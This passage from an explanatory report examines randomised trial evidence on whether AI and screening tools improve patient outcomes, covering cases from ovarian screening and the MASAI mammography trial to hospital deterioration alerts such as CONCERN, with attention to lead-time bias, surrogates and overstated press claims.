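Even when every step of the care pathway succeeds, an early diagnosis prolongs a patient's life only if treatment works better early than late, which is not always the case. This problem long predates AI and is most serious in screening, which looks for disease in people without symptoms.

### Survival can rise when nobody lives longer

People often judge screening by survival, the share of patients still alive a given number of years after diagnosis. Suppose a man is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after he develops a cough, and dies of it three years later, at 70. If screening had found the cancer when he was 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but seven years after diagnosis. In 100 such patients, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%. The four extra years are the lead time, the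 time between detection by screening and the point when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Lead-time bias is the error of counting those years as longer life.

Screening also tends to catch the milder cases, an effect known as length bias. Suppose that every year 100 people develop a slow tumour, which a scan can detect for four years before symptoms appear, and another 100 develop a fast one, which a scan can detect for only one year. At any time, 400 people have a detectable slow tumour and 100 have a detectable fast one. A single round of screening with a perfect test would find all 500, of which 80% are slow. Only half of the patients who see a doctor because of symptoms have the slow type. If slow tumours eventually kill 10% of patients and fast ones 70%, regardless of when doctors find them, then 22% of the patients found by screening will die of their cancer, compared with 40%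 of those who came with symptoms. Screening has saved no one in this example, but it appears to cut the risk of death almost in half.

Overdiagnosis is the most extreme form of length bias, in which the tumour grows so slowly that it would never have harmed the person. For example, if 100 people in a population of 10,000 would develop symptoms of a cancer, screening might find those 100 cancers and another 50 that are harmless.

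| Among 10,000 people | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a cancer diagnosis | 100 | 150 |
| Die of the cancer | 40 | 40 |
| Share of diagnosed patients who survive it | 60% | 73% |

The 50 extra patients improve the survival figure, but they may have had surgery or radiotherapy they did not need. Doctors usually cannot identify these patients, because someone who stays well after treatment for a harmless tumour looks the same as someone whose life the treatment saved. Researchers therefore have to estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups.

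A randomised comparison of deaths avoids all these errors. It measures time from randomisation instead of diagnosis, and divides the deaths by everyone in the group instead of only those diagnosed. The man with lung cancer dies at 70 in either group. In the table, 40 of 10,000 people die in each group, with or without screening, however many are diagnosed.

### What makes a surrogate trustworthy

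Deaths from a particular cancer are rare and take years to accumulate, so most screening trials rely on a surrogate outcome such as the stage at diagnosis. A good surrogate must predict the patient outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must also predict its effect on the patient outcome. For example, grey hair predicts death within ten years because older people have more of it, but dyeing it does not postpone death.

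Patient records can show whether a surrogate predicts an outcome. But several randomised trials that measured both are needed to show whether a method's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Suppose that in past trials, screening methods that cut the number of advanced cancers by 10%, 20% and 30% cut deaths by about 5%, 10% and 15%. A new method that cut advanced cancers by 20% could then be expected to cut deaths by about 10%. If the past methods had all cut advanced cancers by 20% but cut deaths by anywhere from 0% to 20%, the surrogate would be of little use.

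Even a good record with older tests may not apply to a new one. A more sensitive test can find milder disease, and treating it may do less good.

### More early ovarian cancers in UKCTOCS

Stage at diagnosis strongly predicts survival in ovarian cancer. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) gives survival rates of more than 90% for women diagnosed at stage I, the earliest. Five-year survival is 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. Finding more of these cancers at stage I therefore seemed very likely to save lives.

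To test this, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomised 202,638 postmenopausal women between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had a yearly blood test for a protein called CA125, with an ultrasound scan if the pattern of results over time suggested a high risk. Another quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan, and half had no screening. Screening stopped in 2011, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020. Specialists who did not know which group a woman belonged to decided whether she had died of ovarian or tubal cancer.

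| | Blood test, then ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 50,625 | 101,314 |
| Ovarian or tubal cancers | 522 (10.3 per 1,000) | 1,016 (10.0 per 1,000) |
| Deaths from these cancers | 296 (5.8 per 1,000) | 619 (6.1 per 1,000) |

The blood test raised the number of cancers detected at stage I by 47.2%, but it did not significantly reduce deaths (p = 0.58). Screening by ultrasound alone did not significantly reduce deaths either.

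The groups had almost the same rate of cancer, so overdiagnosis does not explain the result. Screening moved some diagnoses to an earlier stage, but too few. Stage I and II cancers together rose by 39.2%, while stage III and IV cancers together fell by only 10.2%, with a confidence interval from 21.3% fewer to 2.4% more. The percentages differ because early cancers were the smaller group. If 25 of every 100 cancers would have been early without screening, a 39% increase adds about 10 women to that group, and a 10% fall among the other 75 removes about eight from the late-stage group.

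A rough forecast from the late-stage figures would have been about 9% fewer deaths. If eight women in 100 moved from a stage with about 20% survival to one with 90%, five or six fewer would die, out of about 60 deaths. The observed reduction was about 4%, and the raw counts are compatible with anything from about 17% fewer deaths to 10% more. The trial therefore does not rule out an effect of screening, but it makes a benefit on the scale of the stage I figures very unlikely. Menon and colleagues concluded that screening trials need cancer mortality as their primary outcome, and said they could not recommend this screening for the general population.

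The trial's earlier results had looked more promising. After a median of 11 years, they suggested about 15% fewer deaths with the blood test. The difference was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups seemed to be widening. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* used an economic model to extrapolate those results over the women's lifetimes. It estimated a cost of £8,864 for each additional year of life in full health, and described the lifetime results as promising but the long-term effect as very uncertain. After five more years of follow-up, the gap had narrowed.

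### More atrial fibrillation in LOOP

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain can cause a stroke, and anticoagulants (blood thinners) reduce the risk. Many people have atrial fibrillation without knowing it, so searching for it might prevent strokes.

*The ABC‐Stroke Risk Score and Effects of Atrial Fibrillation Screening* describes the design of the Danish LOOP trial, which searched for atrial fibrillation about as thoroughly as possible. The trial enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but had at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. One in four received an implanted recorder that monitored their heartbeat continuously, and the rest had usual care. Patients were offered anticoagulants if the recorder detected an episode lasting at least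 six minutes and senior cardiologists confirmed it.

Clinicians in LOOP acted on what the technology found, unlike those in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Three times as many people in the recorder group as in the control group learned that they had atrial fibrillation, and three times as many started anticoagulants. Yet *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that the number of strokes did not fall significantly despite the extra treatment.

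One reason may be that atrial fibrillation caused few of the strokes. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, a later analysis of the trial, found that strokes from clots formed in the heart were relatively rare. It also found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes. If 20 of every 100 strokes came from such clots, screening found half of the people at risk, and anticoagulants prevented two-thirds of their strokes, screening would prevent about seven of every 100 strokes. A trial of 6,000 people would probably miss an effect that small.

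The recorders also found a mild form of the disease. According to *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, a 2026 review, most of the episodes were brief. A short heart trace in a clinic has a one in ten chance of detecting atrial fibrillation in someone who has it a tenth of the time, but only about a one in 88,000 chance in someone who has a single six-minute episode a year. Doctors learned how dangerous atrial fibrillation is largely from patients whose disease ordinary tests could detect, and that knowledge may not apply to people whose disease only an implant can detect. The review adds that LOOP was not designed to compare patients with short and long episodes, so the trial does not show that anticoagulants are useless for everyone with brief ones.

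A less intensive search may find people with more to gain. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) contrasts LOOP with STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial with a more favourable result. STROKESTOP randomised 28,768 people aged 75 or 76, and those who accepted the invitation to screening recorded their heartbeat with a hand-held device twice a day for two weeks. Such spot checks are more likely to find people who are often in atrial fibrillation. But the two trials also differed in size and in whom they enrolled, so the type of atrial fibrillation they found may not explain the difference in their results.

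### Older software in American mammography

Clinics in the United States widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer, before anyone had good evidence that it helped. This older software marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologist to check. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, summarises a large study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, after clinics introduced CAD. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Detection of invasive cancers, which have spread into that tissue, did not rise.

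Even the additional in situ cancers could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). CAD also caused more false alarms and raised costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

### How MASAI used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a newer program, Transpara, in Sweden's national screening programme. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and MASAI compared this double reading with a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists read each one.

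Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists still decided whether to call each woman back for further tests, although they had instructions to recall those in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

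The scores sorted the women effectively. In the first analysis, of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group were among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and only six were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7.

In the table, the full trial's detection results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and its final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

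| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. They also detected 24% more invasive cancers, a clear improvement on the CAD study. Specificity was equal, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

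### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening test that did not detect them and before the next one is due. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. They chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, because a screening service short of radiologists might accept a small increase in interval cancers if it saved a lot of radiologists' time.

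The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. It was not below 1.00, so the trial did not confirm its secondary hypothesis that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or about 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more per 1,000 women.

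The margin made a difference to the verdict. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed to show non-inferiority.

The figure of 12% in press accounts comes from the ratio of 0.88. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which is 12% fewer after adjusting for the slightly different group sizes. This difference may be due to chance rather than AI. When events are rare, the difference between two counts varies by chance by roughly the square root of their sum. Here that is the square root of 175, or about 13, which is larger than the observed difference of 11. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, a gap at least this large would still appear in about four trials out of ten (p = 0.41).

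Many accounts left out that the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse, though ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* does mention it. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the company that makes Transpara, says that the software contributed to a 12% reduction. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrongly refers to "significant decreases". McDonald, in *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, writes that women screened with AI were "12% less likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer" in the following years. Readers could take this to mean that fewer of them had breast cancer overall, but counting screening and follow-up together, 420 women in the AI group were diagnosed, compared with 355 in the other group.

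Non-inferiority is still a valuable result. A screening service short of radiologists now has randomised evidence that it can drop almost half of the readings without a large rise in interval cancers.

### The tumour subgroups

Press accounts also reported fewer aggressive interval cancers. The next table compares each difference with the variation that chance would typically produce, again estimated as the square root of the total.

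| Interval cancers | With AI | Double reading | Difference | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 11 | 13 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 14 | 13 |
| Larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | 10 | 9 |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 16 | 10 |

Luminal A tumours grow slowly, so the last row, which excludes them, counts the more aggressive cancers. A difference has to be about twice the typical chance variation to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of these does. The non-luminal A result, which ScreenPoint Medical announced as "27% fewer aggressive cancers", comes closest at 1.6 times.

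Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, meaning that they did not use them to test a hypothesis. This is sensible because the more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a sizeable difference by chance. The rows also overlap, since a large, invasive, non-luminal A tumour is counted in every row, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The table leaves out in situ interval cancers, which, unlike the invasive cancers, were slightly more numerous in the AI group, with seven compared with four in the other group. The pattern among the invasive cancers is encouraging and would be important if another trial found it too.

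### Why interval cancers are a better measure than detection

An AI program can raise the detection rate by finding harmless tumours, but finding them does not reduce interval cancers. To prevent an interval cancer, screening has to find a tumour that would otherwise have been diagnosed within about two years, usually because of symptoms. These are also the most important cancers for screening to catch. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and that a higher proportion of the patients die.

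Better detection often does not reduce interval cancers. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes X-rays from several angles. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. Newer software can have the same limitation. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

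Screening cannot find some interval cancers because they do not show on the mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed and that 41% had not been visible at all. The rest had shown faint signs. AI marked the correct location in 35% of the women.

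Another approach is to use AI to choose women for a different scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Such a large effect is plausible because MRI can show tumours that a mammogram cannot. But early detection failure, like interval cancers, is a surrogate for the women's long-term outcomes.

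### What interval cancers cannot settle

Lead time also affects the number of interval cancers. If screening finds a tumour six months before it would have caused symptoms, there is one fewer interval cancer, whether or not the earlier treatment helps. Researchers would need several trials that measured both interval cancers and deaths before they could use the first to predict the second with confidence.

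The number of deaths that AI could prevent in MASAI is also small. Suppose that AI prevented 11 interval cancers among 53,000 women, that a quarter of those 11 women would have died of their cancer, and that earlier treatment saved half of those who would have died. AI would then have prevented one or two deaths, far too few for a comparison of deaths in MASAI to be likely to show a benefit, even if AI-supported screening does save lives.

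Because women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should have had a cancer that would eventually cause symptoms. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all of these would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Most of the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have come to light at the next screening or later, or that would never have caused harm. Chance may account for some of them.

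The rise in sensitivity doesn't help to separate these possibilities. Nobody knows how many women had cancer on the day of their mammogram, so the researchers divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. This gives 338 ÷ 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 ÷ 355 (73.8%) without it. A harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success in this calculation. If AI had found the same 338 cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ 431 (78.4%), a rise about 70% as large as the one the trial reported.

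Experts disagree about what the extra cancers mean. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, argues that they suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But lead time, length bias or overdiagnosis would also produce more small tumours that have not spread, so finding them does not show that a programme saves lives. UKCTOCS, a trial of ovarian cancer screening, also found more early cancers but did not significantly reduce deaths from the disease.

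The grade of the in situ cancers is better evidence for the panel's view. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in them. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. However, ScienceBlog points out that AI led to more diagnoses of in situ and luminal A cancers at screening, but no fewer of these cancers appeared in the following two years. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but so would early detection of slow-growing cancers that would have caused trouble in five or ten years, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two.

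Estimates for mammography in general vary too much to settle the question. *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* (Allegretto) reports a British study that put overdiagnosis at about 3.7% of the cancers found at screening. But *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (AuntMinnie, 2017) describes a Danish study which found that, over 17 years, organised screening had greatly increased the number of early cancers without measurably reducing the number of advanced ones.

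### The next screening round

Most of the published criticism of MASAI concerns its length and its setting. The radiologists Hall interviewed noted that the trial covered a single round of screening, so the benefits might not last. They also doubted how well the results apply to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. With single reading, there is no second reader for AI to replace, and MASAI did not compare AI with single reading. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. The trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and all the images were read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists. EDITH, an English trial launched in November 2026, is set to involve nearly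 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The MASAI researchers' plans address several of these points. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that they will study the next screening round and the longer-term effect on the number of advanced cancers. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram, running the software on the control group's images, and analysing cost-effectiveness.

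Advanced cancers are a sensible measure after UKCTOCS, in which the large rise in early cancers was misleading and the small fall in late ones better reflected the effect on deaths. The next screening round could also show whether the extra cancers in the AI group were harmless or had been found early. If AI found them early, fewer cancers should remain to be found in that group, and the gap of 65 diagnoses between the groups should close. If they were harmless, the gap should persist.

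This test works only if the control group continues to be screened without AI. If both groups have AI-supported screening next time, the software will find harmless cancers in the control group too, and the gap will close whether or not the original 65 were overdiagnosed. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, so it may be hard to keep AI out of the control group's screening.

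## Trials that counted deaths and later illness

A trial that counts deaths or serious illness does not need a surrogate outcome. Such trials are most practical in hospitals, where many patients are ill enough to die within weeks. Most of the AI trials that have counted deaths tested alerts about hospital inpatients.

### The heart-trace alert in Taiwan

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of dying soon. The researchers individually randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians, so a physician could have patients in both arms.

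In the alert arm, the physician received an AI report, which included a warning if the patient's risk score for death was higher than 95% of scores in a reference population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded this threshold, because they were sicker than the reference population. Patients in the control arm had usual care.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm died, compared with 4.3% in the control arm, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two arms over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the death rate was 17% lower in the alert arm.

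The result is barely statistically significant. If each arm had about 8,000 patients, about 55 fewer people died with the alert, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 25. The confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from less than one to 13 per 1,000 patients.

Death from any cause was a sensible outcome for this trial. Physicians knew which patients had alerts, but that knowledge could not affect whether a patient was recorded as dead. The count also includes any deaths that the extra treatment caused.

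### The effect in high-risk patients

Among patients with high-risk heart traces, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the August 2026 review, calls for caution because the benefit was concentrated in this subgroup. Subgroup results can mislead, but Lin and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, and the software scored patients in both arms, so the high-risk patients in each were comparable. Only high-risk traces triggered warnings, so any benefit from the warnings should appear in these patients.

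It is less clear how the alert saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert arm received more intensive care, which may have caught complications early. They also had fewer cardiac deaths, 0.2% compared with 2.4% in the other arm, a hazard ratio of 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56). With about 800 high-risk patients in each arm, that would be roughly two deaths instead of 19. The 93% reduction is probably an overestimate, and the confidence interval is also compatible with a reduction of 44%.

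Seventeen fewer cardiac deaths would also explain only about a third of the roughly 55 fewer deaths overall, so most of the rest would have to come from other causes. This is plausible, because a high score in the control arm also predicted death from cancer and from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seems to detect severe illness in general as well as heart disease. Among higher-risk patients, its score rose with heart rate and with the Modified Early Warning Score, a simple measure that hospitals already use to spot deteriorating patients. An alert based on that simpler measure might have saved some of the same patients, but the trial compared the AI alert only with usual care.

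### Doubts about the Taiwanese result

Treating patients from both arms could have biased the trial in either direction. Contamination, as in the AI Consult trial, would hide some of the benefit. But intensive care beds are limited, so if alerts moved some patients ahead of control patients in the queue, the difference between the arms would exaggerate what a hospital could gain by using the alert for everyone.

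The software's developers helped run the trial. Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center has licensed the algorithm to the computer manufacturer Quanta, and 13 of the trial's authors may profit from its use outside the country's military hospitals. The internal medicine review still rated the trial at low risk of bias in every category. Independent researchers could build a similar model from the published training code, but the trained model is proprietary.

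The effect might be smaller at a hospital whose doctors already recognise most of these patients, or at one with no spare intensive care beds. An independent group could address both the doubts about setting and the narrow margin of statistical significance by repeating the trial in another country.

### Two related trials by the same group

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a later trial by some of the same researchers, with 13,631 inpatients. The software alerted doctors who were not heart specialists that a patient probably had a low ejection fraction. This alert had a different purpose from the one in the earlier trial, so the later trial is not a replication. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, but 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17).

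The extra diagnoses were too few to change the death rate measurably. The alert arm had about 27 more diagnoses, or four per 1,000 patients. Even if a quarter of those patients would otherwise have died within the month and the diagnosis saved them all, there would have been seven fewer deaths out of about 300.

The review rated this trial at high risk of bias. The researchers allocated patients by medical record number, which staff can predict. They also changed the definition of the primary outcome and the length of follow-up. They updated the trial's registration after data collection ended.

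The group's cluster-randomised trial of heart-attack detection was larger, with 43,234 patients. It used software to recognise ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked. Cardiologists reopen the artery with a balloon, and doing so quickly saves more heart muscle. The main measure was therefore the time from hospital arrival to the balloon. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reports that this time was 14 minutes shorter with AI.

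Only 145 of the 43,234 patients had this type of heart attack. If 7% of them had died, about ten deaths would have occurred across both arms, so the trial had no realistic chance of showing an effect on survival. Time to treatment is a process outcome, but a fairly good one here. Patients in this trial were treated sooner with AI, whereas in LungIMPACT AI sped up the X-ray report but not the treatment.

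### INFANT and the children at two years

Researchers counted patient outcomes in trials of diagnostic software well before the current wave of AI. During labour, midwives and doctors can monitor a continuous trace of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. The INFANT software analyses this trace and shows a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal the trace is, but it doesn't recommend what to do.

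*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) randomised 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. All the women had continuous fetal heart rate monitoring, and half also had software that interpreted the readings. The first primary outcome combined stillbirth during labour, death within 28 days, brain injury and certain admissions to a neonatal unit.

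| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Babies analysed | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Any poor outcome | 172 | 171 |
| Stillbirth or newborn death | 7 | 6 |
| Moderate or severe brain injury | 18 | 21 |
| Admission with signs of harm at birth | 147 | 144 |

The risk ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Most of the poor outcomes were admissions. With only 13 deaths, the trial provides very little evidence about survival.

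The second primary outcome was the children's development at age two, which parents reported in a questionnaire on thinking and language. Average scores were 98.0 with the software and 97.2 without it. The adjusted difference was 0.63 points (−0.98 to 2.25), smaller than the three-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect. Four children in each group had cerebral palsy, and about 6% in each had a major disability.

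These results came from 6,707 children, and the families who replied differed from the rest of the trial. The researchers also left out children who had a poor outcome at birth, who were the most likely to have lasting harm. Leaving them out probably didn't hide a large difference, because the two groups had almost the same number of poor outcomes at birth. Death records covered many more children. By age two, excluding stillbirths, 29 of about 21,500 children had died in the software group and 35 of about 21,600 in the other group.

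### Why the software did not help

Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected that much poor care happened because staff failed to recognise abnormal traces. An expert panel reviewed babies with serious outcomes and found that better care might have made a difference for 14 of 35 babies in the software group and 13 of 36 in the group without it. In most of those cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but not responded properly. As in the AI Consult trial, staff did not always make better decisions when they had better information.

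False alarms were also common. An expert examined the last red alert in each of 473 traces and judged that 58% reflected valid concerns about the baby. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead.

Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, call INFANT a cautionary example of how greater accuracy may not improve outcomes. The false alarms make the example less clear, because the trial did not establish that the software interpreted traces more accurately than the staff did.

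Acting on the trace may also do little for the baby, in which case software that interprets it better can add little. Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour*, note that continuous monitoring, compared with listening to the heartbeat at intervals, reduced seizures in newborns but made no clear difference to other illness or deaths. It also led to more operative deliveries.

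*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* argues that the results are questionable because the same staff cared for women in both arms. Working with the software may have taught them to interpret traces better without it, and staff may also perform better because they know they are in a trial. Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen the first problem. They expected the software to help mainly clinicians who were poor at recognising patterns, and thought these clinicians would learn little from it. The trial did not test this assumption, so some contamination remains possible.

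### Randomised trials of deterioration alerts

Hospitals have used software for years to warn staff that a patient on a ward is getting worse. In an early trial, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), 10.4% of the patients the software flagged died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But telling a nurse about the alert did not change the share of flagged patients who died or the share who moved to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* instead sent the alerts to a rapid response team, specialists who come to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. Among its 571 patients, 17.8% moved to intensive care with the alerts and 18.2% without them.

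A newer and much bigger trial, of a program called CONCERN, reported a large reduction in deaths. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often and writes more notes, sometimes long before blood pressure or test results change. CONCERN uses these patterns in nurses' records to show the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 74 wards and intensive care units in two American health systems, half randomised to CONCERN and half to usual care. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN (0.55%) and 265 of 27,869 with usual care (0.95%). The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78). NEJM Journal Watch describes the difference as one fewer death for every 250 patients.

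The average stay was also about 9% shorter, at 158 hours instead of 173, although the paper's summary gives 11.2%. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter. Rossetti and colleagues think earlier transfers let doctors act before it was too late.

### How CONCERN counted deaths

CONCERN's effect on deaths was well past the threshold for statistical significance, but the way the researchers counted deaths could have biased the result. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, whether death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A patient who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later was therefore counted as a transfer, not a death.

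The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected with CONCERN. If a third of the extra transferred patients later died, about a third of the apparent reduction in deaths would disappear. The difference in sepsis makes the reduction look smaller, because fewer patients in the CONCERN group had sepsis as their first event, so the researchers followed more of them for a possible death.

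The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any bad event. A red icon may prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with the family. If this led to more such orders on CONCERN wards, the trial would have excluded more of the patients closest to death from that arm.

Intensive care units were also unevenly split, making up 12 of the 37 usual-care units but only 9 of the 37 CONCERN units. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which partly explains why the adjusted ratio of 0.64 shows a smaller reduction than the 0.58 from the raw rates. Counting every hospital death and assigning it to the patient's first unit would show how much of the reduction is real.

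### Randomised trials in sepsis

Sepsis can kill within hours, and a timely alert could help by speeding up antibiotics, which may prevent death. The internal medicine review includes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In an American trial of 598 patients, an alert to doctors and a pharmacist cut the typical time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group then spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. This measure is close to a true patient outcome because it combines survival with time at home.

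In a cluster-randomised trial of 574 patients in Thailand, the median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the AI alert and 50 minutes with a conventional one. A four-minute gain is unlikely to save many lives, and the trial was too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths. An older randomised trial in intensive care reported fewer deaths, but it had only 142 patients.

### Comparing deaths before and after an alert

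Many hospitals introduce an alert and check whether fewer patients die. For example, hiring more nurses might lower a hospital's death rate among high-risk patients from 10% in one year to 9% in the next and 8% in the third. If the hospital switched on an alert at the start of the third year, the death rate that year would be 16% below the earlier average of 9.5%, and the alert would appear to have worked, even though a similar hospital without the alert would have shown the same fall.

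Hospitals may be more likely to buy an alert after a year with unusually many deaths. Deaths would probably fall the next year anyway, so this can also make an alert appear to reduce deaths when it has no effect.

A New Jersey study published in July 2026 shows how hard such results are to interpret. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when that risk is very high. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alerts.

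The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by an estimated 18% after the researchers' adjustment. Part of the raw improvement therefore came from differences between the patients in the before and after periods. Adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

As well as changing the software, the hospitals trained staff and sent the alerts directly to rapid response teams, which saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%. One of the senior researchers credited "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower death rate. According to Becker's Hospital Review, preparations for the alert began in 2023, while the hospital group was still moving to a new electronic record system. The lower death rate may be real but result more from the teams' work than from the AI.

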